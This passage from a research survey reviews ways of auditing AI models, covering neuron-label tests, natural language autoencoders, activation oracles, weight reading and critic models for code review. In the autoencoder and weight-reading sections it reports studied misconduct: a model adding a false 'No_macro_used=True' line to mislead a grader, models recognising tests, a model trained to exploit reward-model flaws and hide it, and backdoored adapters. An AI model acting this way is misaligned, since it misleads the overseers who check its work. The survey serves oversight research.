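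The choice of test inputs can also hide errors in a label. Many human evaluations show people the inputs that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label matches. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall. If a neuron in an image model responds to lizards, the label "animals" will match all its top images, and the test won't reveal that the neuron ignores dogs.

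They instead measure the correlation between the neuron's activation and the concept's presence across the whole set of images. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label, so they sampled more heavily from images where the neuron's activation and a cheap model's guess about the concept were both informative, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This cut the cost about thirtyfold. A better way of combining the raters' answers cut it about another fivefold, bringing the cost of the whole study down from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

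Raters made mistakes about 13% of the time, so their answers need to be combined carefully. When a concept is rare, incorrect reports that it is present can outnumber correct ones, just as false alarms can outnumber real finds when an auditor looks for rare faults. A newer model may make fewer rating mistakes, but it faces the same problem.

### Swapping activations

Passing this test shows that the neuron contains information about a concept, but not that the target uses that information. The Stanford researchers tested whether the target uses it with an *interchange intervention*, which replaces a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another.

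GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". To test a neuron labelled "years", the researchers would record its activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the 2023 prompt again with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's usual one. If the neuron carries the year for this task, the model should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects the answer.

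The researchers built two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs, places and people's names. One task was to name a country's capital, and another was to put a verb into the past tense. They used only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, so that a failure would suggest a wrong label rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Each test used 256 pairs of prompts, and the score was the share of pairs where the swap produced the expected answer.

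The researchers never found a task in which swapping a single neuron had the expected effect. This is only weak evidence against the labels, because a model may spread the year across hundreds of neurons, each of which contributes a little. They therefore also ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's labels tied them to a concept, swapped the top few per cent together, and compared the effect with swapping the same number of random neurons. On most tasks the two swaps worked about equally well. Swapping neurons with labels about numbers worked slightly better than swapping random ones.

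The researchers also chose neurons directly from their activations, taking those that activated strongly on words for the concept and weakly on other words. Swapping these neurons had far larger effects than swapping the ones the labels pointed to. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Some neurons therefore did matter for these tasks, but GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to them. Choosing which neurons to edit at random would have worked about as well as using the labels.

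A swap that works on one task strongly supports a label, but a swap that fails only lowers confidence in it, because the neuron might be important for another task the auditor hasn't tried.

### One label, start to finish

The "days of the week" neuron can show how the two tests work together. The Stanford researchers described the pattern of errors below, but the counts are invented for this example.

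1. The auditor collects 20 sentences that mention a day. The neuron activates on 12, so precision is 12/20 = 0.60. Most of the failures are sentences such as "Thursday is usually reserved for shopping", where "on" doesn't come before the day.
2. The auditor collects 20 passages that activate the neuron. Only 9 mention a day, so recall is 9/20 = 0.45. Many of the others contain "on Facebook" or "on Google".
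3. The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.45 / (0.60 + 0.45) = 0.51.
4. The auditor rewrites the label as "a day or website after the word 'on'" and tests it on fresh texts. Precision is now 17/20 and recall 16/20, so F1 rises to 0.82.
5. For the swap, the auditor uses prompts such as "Yesterday was Wednesday. Today is", which the target completes with "Thursday". The auditor inserts the neuron's activation from the same prompt with "Sunday" and checks whether the answer changes to "Monday". It does so in 3 of 256 pairs, compared with 2 of 256 for a random neuron.

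The auditor now has a good description of when the neuron activates, but no evidence that the target uses it to keep track of days. Switching it off probably wouldn't stop the target from talking about Thursdays. The new label also suggests that the auditor chose the wrong task. A neuron that responds to both "on Tuesday" and "on Facebook" may help the target predict what comes after such phrases, so the next swap should use prompts that contain them.

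Step 4 requires fresh texts. The auditor wrote the new label to explain the errors on the old texts, so the label would do well on those.

### Other wordings, languages and scripts

Explainers usually work from excerpts mainly in the languages most common in the target's text, and the test sentences tend to be in English. A label could therefore pass every check so far but fail when the same content appears in another form, such as another language.

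Serbian is unusually well suited to testing this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences from news, travel and educational texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Native speakers checked reworded versions of the sentences. The paper tested Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, and took the labels for its sparse autoencoder features from Neuronpedia, a public directory that many researchers use.

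Karne first checked that the features track meaning at all. On average, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the features that either one activated, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that were active on both versions of a sentence and had labels describing its content, such as "political leaders". If the label holds generally, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in other forms. The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which it wasn't.

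| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the deepest one tested, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. The true gap is likely smaller, because Karne had picked features that were already active on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this bias. Language, wording and meaning are identical, yet the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at that layer. For example, one feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic.

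The likely reason is how much text in each language the target saw in training. In Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text, English makes up 40% to 45% of pages, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, with much of the Serbian in Latin script. The miss rates follow the same order. Karne can't confirm the cause directly, because nobody outside Google knows exactly what Gemma was trained on.

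Some misses may be less serious than they look. Karne recorded only the features active on the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss. In other cases, a more general feature might have been active instead, such as one for sport rather than Olympic athletes. Either way, an auditor who monitors a target through the original feature would see nothing.

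Karne checked a sample of the failing features by hand and found that most of the labels were accurate for the excerpts that activated the features most. The labels therefore describe real concepts but don't show how widely they apply. An auditor who plans to use a "deception" feature on a chatbot with users in Belgrade should test it in Serbian, in both Cyrillic and Latin scripts. If the feature matters only in English, the auditor should at least test it on reworded English sentences, where labels still failed in 7% to 15% of cases.

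### A network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that labels of an untrained network often don't score much worse than labels of a trained one. A good score therefore doesn't by itself show that a label describes something the network has learned.

They used open models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several versions of each model with random weights, including one in which they replaced every trained weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and random versions, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 is newer than Pythia, and the version they used is about ten times the size of the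 largest Pythia model they tested.

Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly with a test called *fuzzing*. A judge, here also Llama, reads the label and a passage with some tokens marked, then decides whether the label describes the marked tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained version across most layers. In the smallest model, labels for the random versions scored noticeably lower, so the test can sometimes distinguish random versions from trained ones.

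Labels for one version scored close to chance at every model size. This version kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input every time it appeared, so the word "cat" never had the same input twice. The fuzzing test therefore does respond to whether a feature goes with the same words each time.

That also suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still gives a token the same initial vector each time it appears, so a sparse autoencoder can find features that respond to one word or a few. A label such as "the word 'however'" would be true of such a feature, and easy to write and score. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

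The scores measure how well labels fit, but a label can fit well by describing something that was already in the target's input. An auditor who reports an average label score should also report the score for a randomised copy of the target and a measure of how many different tokens each feature responds to. If the two scores are close, the average is not evidence that the labels describe anything the target learned.

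### Scoring well without reading the label

Chen (2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a judge can get a high score on several widely used test sets without using the label at all, because of the way software builds the items.

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small mark more tokens in passages that don't activate the feature than in passages that do, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A typical test has 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones. In the activating passages, the software marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. The other passages have no activations, so the software marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions. That number is the average count of tokens with any activation in the activating passages, rounded up. It is higher because it includes tokens below the 30% threshold.

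A judge could therefore ignore the label and count the marks in each passage, answering "no" if the passage has the fixed number and "yes" otherwise. In one stored test, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so this rule gave the right answer for all 25 passages. Over 1,001 tests of 500 features, the rule had a *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.969. The language models that had read the labels scored 0.838.

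Chen's counting rule requires the fixed number in advance. But a version that uses only the marks it is given scored 0.902 on 500 new features, still higher than the language models' 0.844.

Tests that score predicted activations contain different clues to the answer. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. A simulator that predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest, whatever the label, gets an average correlation of 0.732.

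OpenAI's 2023 data files list the five passages that most activate each neuron before the random ones. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. Averaged over 400 neurons, this scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. But the result shows that much of the score depends on telling active passages from inactive ones, and little of it on knowing which words matter.

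Chen separates the two parts with an identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r is the usual simulation score, r_w is the correlation within passages after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages. η measures how much of the real variation lies between passages, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η̂ does the same for the predictions. If a simulator gives every token in a passage the same value, η̂ is 1, the first term disappears and the score can't exceed η. In OpenAI's data η averaged 0.288, so a simulator that predicted each passage's true average for every token would have beaten GPT-4's by a wide margin.

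A label such as "legal documents" should earn credit for picking out the right passages. But that doesn't show that it predicts differences between individual tokens within a passage, so r_w is worth reporting separately.

Real judges mostly seem not to use these shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of passage had marks drawn in the same way, the counting rule did no better than chance, while Llama-3.1-70B's score changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed more likely to be using a shortcut, because it accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the centre token was unmarked, though those passages may also have been harder. Chen did not find that the shortcuts had changed which features or autoencoders scored higher in published comparisons.

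Training a scorer on such data is riskier. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages without labels, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with labels. The model trained with labels did use them, since it lost more than half its score when Chen replaced the label with a blank. Still, anyone who trains a simulator to cut costs, as the Transluce researchers did for Llama, should check how well it performs without a label.

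The simplest safeguard is to shuffle the labels, so that each feature gets another feature's label, and score again. Chen did this on new passages cut at random positions, using a commercial decision model called Jev as the simulator. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 and 0.019. These scores are much lower than 0.732, but unlike that number, they are evidence about the labels. Chen also recommends reporting the best score that any rule can get on the same items without using the labels.

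### What the neuron adds to the output

Everything so far, apart from the swaps, concerns what makes a neuron activate. A label can describe that correctly but omit how the neuron's activation then affects the model.

Shone and Dunlap explain that a neuron multiplies its activation by a list of numbers, its *output vector*, and adds the result to the running total that later layers read. The context determines how much of the vector the neuron adds, and whether it adds or subtracts, but the vector never changes. One can therefore check which words the vector makes more likely without looking at any excerpts.

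This explains the neuron that promotes "John" for both the password tool and the Gospel author. Its inputs mix computer security with the New Testament, but its output has one function, which its automatic label missed. Shone and Dunlap note that this neuron has an effect only when its activation is negative, so the reverse of its output vector promotes "John". An auditor who read the vector without checking the sign would get the neuron's role backwards.

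The same distinction helps explain why their figure for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once was only about 1% or less. Many neurons could activate on unrelated texts without raising that figure, because a neuron that adds "John" in two very different settings still contributes one concept each time.

Shone and Dunlap also tested output vectors by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Reading the vector is therefore a fairly general check that takes little effort, but it doesn't replace an intervention. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons tended to represent related concepts. That fits the Stanford researchers' failure to change an answer by swapping one neuron, and it is a reason not to reject a label because of that failure alone.

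### What a stronger explainer would fix

A better explainer would probably avoid some of these errors. GPT-4 overlooked the word "on" before the days of the week and missed that a neuron for small changes also responds to large ones. At least 6 of the 100 faulty labels that the Stanford researchers inspected had this problem with opposites. An explainer that can write its own test sentences should catch many such cases. Stricter instructions may be enough to fix vague wording, though the researchers suggest going further and writing explanations in something like a programming language.

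Most of the unexpected activations, however, were on coherent topics unrelated to the label. A stronger explainer could list all of these topics only if its excerpts included them, and each one would make the label longer. For the "John" neuron, the explainer lacked information. Even a weak model could probably have written "John" if it had been given the words that the neuron promotes.

A stronger explainer wouldn't have helped with Serbian. Karne compared labels by Claude Sonnet with labels by the smaller Gemini Flash Lite. At layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text with one model's labels and 1.36 times as often with the other's, so the weakness is in the features. The labels could have included this weakness if the explainer had been given excerpts from several languages, but nobody has yet tested this.

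Random networks and scoring shortcuts are measurement problems that make it harder to tell whether newer explainers are better at all. Chen compared the labels that GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o mini wrote for the same GPT-2 features. On Neuronpedia's stored passages, GPT-4o mini's labels scored 0.098 higher. On the passages cut at random positions, the difference fell to 0.062, and GPT-4o mini's labels scored higher on only 30 of 49 features, which could easily be due to chance.

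## Translating activations and weights into text

An auditor can train a model to describe a whole activation in a few sentences, instead of labelling neurons or features one by one and working out how they combine. Researchers usually build this model from the model being audited, so a newer model only helps train it or reads its descriptions. More recently, some researchers have given newer models the audited model's raw weights to read.

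### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, consists of two models. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both start as copies of the target, and training goes roughly like this:

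1. Run text through the target and record the activation on one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Teach both copies the basic task, because an untrained copy given an activation writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stops. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
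3. Have the verbalizer describe new activations in its own words, and have the reconstructor rebuild them.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors. A further penalty helps to keep the text readable.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The score is the share of variance explained:

score = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

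A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text was no more useful than a constant guess. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The verbalizer is therefore no newer or more capable than the target, and has the same lineage. Opus 4.5, which wrote the starting descriptions, is newer than one target, Claude Haiku 3.5, and older than another, Claude Opus 4.6.

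### What Anthropic found with it

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript with a Russian answer, the NLA text mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers had stayed in the original language. They later found matching training data, which supported the explanation independently of the NLA text.

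In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA text described this as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned a grader.

The researchers also used NLAs to estimate how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA's text for any of them referred to a test. If a judge wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate on real conversations suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still recommend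 using the measure only for comparisons. In a test where the model could resort to blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test.

In the clearest cross-generation result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited a version of the older Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models (models that score answers during training) and to hide this. With an NLA but no access to the training data, Sonnet 4.6 found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% with other interpretability tools. Most audits still failed, even with the NLA. The choice of layer also mattered, since the text from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

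Starting as a copy of the modified model probably helped the verbalizer here. The modified model had learned about its biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study, and the verbalizer sometimes named the study even though the NLA's own training text didn't include it. The verbalizer may have supplied the name from its own memory, whereas a separate newer model would have had no way to know it. The name shows that the modified model had learned about the study, but it is weaker evidence that the activation being explained contained it.

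### When the text is wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs made false claims about the target's input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Most false claims were related to the input, and broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

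An auditor can check these claims against the input. Claims about the target's reasoning are harder to check, and their error rate may be different.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training goal allows such errors, because a text can pick out an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose the verbalizer always called contracts "recipes" and the reconstructor learned to read "recipes" as contracts. The reconstructor would rebuild the activations perfectly even though every description was false. Such a blatant swap is unlikely because the verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of a working language model, but a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty could still help the reconstructor.

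Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. The score fell only slightly, so the NLAs weren't relying much on exact wording. This doesn't fully answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a false description such as "recipes" would still be false after translation.

Evidence also suggests that rebuilding activations more accurately doesn't always make the text more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. The rebuilding kept improving, but the text, after early gains, became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. They then added a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims about the input and penalised false ones. The text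 became substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. Using this reward throughout training made the text vague.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the reconstruction goal instead. Its reconstructor models the whole range of activations that could fit a text, which limited the growth of invented claims in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

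Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out facts such as a writer's native language, and it nearly always did better from NLA text about its own activations than from the document itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the document alone. A newer auditor may therefore learn more about a document by reading it than by reading a translation of an older model's activations. The NLA text is useful for finding out what the older model had picked up.

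### Asking questions about activations

An NLA describes whatever best helps rebuild the activation, which may not be what the auditor wants to know. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to take activations as input and answer questions about them, such as whether the target believes it is being tested. Their training includes answering questions with known answers, such as ones about instructions in the target's prompt, and predicting the text around an activation. An oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the target, so it too is not an independent newer model.

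*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds an intermediate step that people can inspect. An encoder reduces the activations to a few active concepts. A decoder receives only those concepts and a question about the target's behaviour, and learns to give answers that predict what the target will do. An auditor who doubts an answer can at least check which concepts the decoder received.

Oracles need to handle kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by training oracles on one set of questions and answers, then giving them quite different tasks. Oracles that started from a trained verbalizer did better than those that started from the plain target. A preparation that needed less compute, in which the model learned to reproduce the text before an activation, often worked about as well. But rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10%.

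The question can also prompt an invented answer. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an invented explanation about brand names being easy to remember. Asking whether the target thinks the user is Russian already suggests an answer, so an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is somewhat stronger evidence.

An oracle may answer correctly without reading the target's thoughts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that. If the text contains a threat, the oracle could say that the target noticed the threat without detecting whether it had.

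*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles built on Qwen3-8B that differ only in which version of the model supplied their training activations. Some versions had learned to keep a secret word, and the study reports that oracles trained on their activations had blind spots for particular concepts. Training an oracle on activations from the model under suspicion could therefore cause it to miss what an auditor is looking for.

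### Reading raw weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10×10 grid, then gave the weights as text to a separate model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September 2026. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the networks. It named all four games correctly, with 99% confidence for Breakout, whose network has 17,253 weights.

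Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test three times for each game, and Astra was right in all 12 runs. Its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was using the weights. The task was easier than it sounds because the inputs had labels such as "agent" and "obstacles", each tied to a square on the grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, drew a heatmap of the first layer with three lines of code, and a person could probably recognise most of the games from it.

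Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original set to see whether Astra could recover more than the layout. For Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified the nine holes and named the game, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. The player actually whacks a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. An auditor would need to know this kind of detail about a network, and the layout doesn't show it.

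Goworek and colleagues then tried language models. They gave Astra two models, or two *adapters* (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), and asked which one was bad. Astra could read the files but not run any code.

| What Astra had to find | Model size | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 190 million | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 190 million | 7 of 10 |
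| Adapter that made a model lie or run a scam | 0.8 billion | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger, two reasoning settings | 0.8 billion | 13 and 17 of 32 |

Guessing would get half of these right on average, so the second and fourth rows aren't good evidence of any ability. Astra never found a trigger or described the bad behaviour. Its reasons could be wrong even when its choice was right. In the first task, it found that some rarely used tokens had been trained in one model and took them for the trigger, but they were probably traces of the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to write. Astra also had a second model for comparison and the information that one of the two was bad, which an auditor of a real older model often won't have.

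Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra failed all four of Takehi and colleagues' tests of whether it could spot a sycophantic language model from weights alone. Once Astra could see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked out the sycophantic model in all three pairs, though guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

These networks are still smaller than a past generation's leading language model. The largest GPT-2 has about 87,000 times as many weights as the Breakout network and nearly twice as many as the model used in the adapter tests.

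Astra got its best-known result by running a model as well as reading it. Takehi and colleagues gave it Python and up to 50 runs of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and asked it to improve the model's maths. It changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to Maier, the edit mainly stopped the model from getting stuck in loops. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Astra had found a real fault in another model, but the model's documentation warned about it.

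Other attempts had mixed results. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 searches for useful edits to two Qwen models, and Astra kept the original weights in six. Three searches on the same maths task gained 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested models on 42 tasks and found that they could read small networks but not yet repair language models. An editor may find a successful edit by searching, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes, so success doesn't prove that it understood the network.

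### Controls for invented explanations

All these methods can produce fluent text that reflects the explainer's priors rather than the contents of the activation or weights. For example, when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights of game networks as a control, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Without this control, its correct answers on the real Pac-Man network might have seemed to show that it could read the weights.

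Repeated runs also help show how reliably a model can interpret weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) tried the smaller Qwen3.8-27B once on each of three games, and it got all three right. Goworek and colleagues found that it was right 38% of the time over 132 runs on the four games, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

For activations, the equivalent control is to keep the prompt the same and swap in an activation from another text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this with a method that ranks candidate phrases by how well they match an activation. The candidates stay fixed, so any change in the ranking must come from the new activation.

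In a hypothetical swap test, an auditor gives an oracle 100 activations from conversations with Russian speakers, and it answers "Russian" for 80 of them. The auditor then asks the same question about 100 activations from conversations with Spanish speakers, and the oracle answers "Russian" for 65. Because the oracle answers "Russian" for most of both groups, its 80% accuracy on the first is weak evidence that it can identify Russian speakers from activations.

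Swapping in another activation won't expose an oracle that reconstructs the nearby text, because the new activation also encodes the text around it. To test for this, the auditor can give a model the transcript without the activations and see whether it does as well as the oracle. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-reading methods, including NLAs, were no better than a model given only the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the target's behaviour. If the target is still available, changing the prompt and rerunning it is a better way to find out.

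When nobody can observe the right answer, the auditor can change the conditions and check whether the text changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real use. The NLA measure of test awareness fell or stayed the same on every test, though some differences were within noise.

The researchers also tested whether the target used what the text described. Opus 4.6 had a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the NLA text to describe even numbers as penalised, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the target's activation. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. In a similar test on a poem, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to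 "mouse" worked only about half the time. As with swaps of single neurons, a failed edit doesn't refute the explanation, because the reconstructor may have rebuilt the activation poorly or the target may keep the information at another layer.

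## Reviewing answers and transcripts

An auditor without access to the target's activations or weights can still read what the target wrote. This might be a single answer, such as a piece of code, or a *transcript*, which for an AI agent records the messages, commands and results from a whole task, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. The auditor looks for errors in the work or misconduct during the task.

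The auditor can write a critique, which shows people where to look, or give a score, which makes it easy to sort thousands of transcripts. It can read each transcript once or several times, with or without the target's reasoning. Whoever sets up the review must also choose a *threshold*, the score at which the auditor flags a transcript. When misconduct is rare, the threshold determines how much of the auditor's output is usable.

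### Models trained to write critiques

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to write critiques that helped people find flaws in summaries. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) adapted the idea by having models criticise and repair their own code.

OpenAI's own next step was CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Both models started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint, so this was not a newer model reviewing an older one. Most of the training used planted bugs:

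1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code, and the contractor ranks them.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

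Planting the bugs mattered because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to check against. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to match the trained critic on inserted bugs. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that a model trained for reviewing can outperform a considerably larger one without that training.

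CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and made trivial complaints, much more often than people did. The more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was to include the real bug and the more likely it was to include a false one. To control this, the researchers had the critic generate 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward-model score + k × number of highlighted passages

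A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a confident critique may have swayed some reviewers.

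### Code review since CriticGPT

OpenAI has since trained the models behind Codex to review code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately gave up some recall for better precision, on the grounds that developers ignore a noisy reviewer. They wanted comments with a high value of:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

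Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If a correct comment saves ten hours, the minimum drops to 2.5%. Auditors looking for a rare but serious fault should therefore tolerate many more false alarms than everyday code reviewers.

Unlike CriticGPT, which was given only a question and an answer, the Codex reviewer can open the rest of the project and run code. This access helped GPT-5 catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, or 46% when Codex wrote all of the code.

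The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks. So far they consider the reviewer about as effective on Codex's code as on people's. But when they reduced how much it could reason, its recall of known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on people's.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a system in which a team of agents searches for bugs in parallel, after which the system checks the findings to remove false ones. A review costs $15 to $25 on average. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't include bad findings that they ignore without marking, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bugs the system misses.

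*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured missed bugs directly. Reviewing agents were given 174 past changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that somebody later fixed, and asked to find the bug. The best agents found about a third. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it only by its comments would have greatly overestimated its ability to find bugs.

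Every model found more of the known bugs after criticising and revising its own reviews. GPT-5-mini gained 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on which judge model did the scoring, and caught up with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's gains were smaller and could have been due to chance. With this extra step, both models found nearly half of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

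These results concern code from established open-source projects, and stronger models than GPT-5.2 have come out since. The results also depend on the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three expert developers on 71.7% of 60 sampled comments, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

### METR's labelled transcripts

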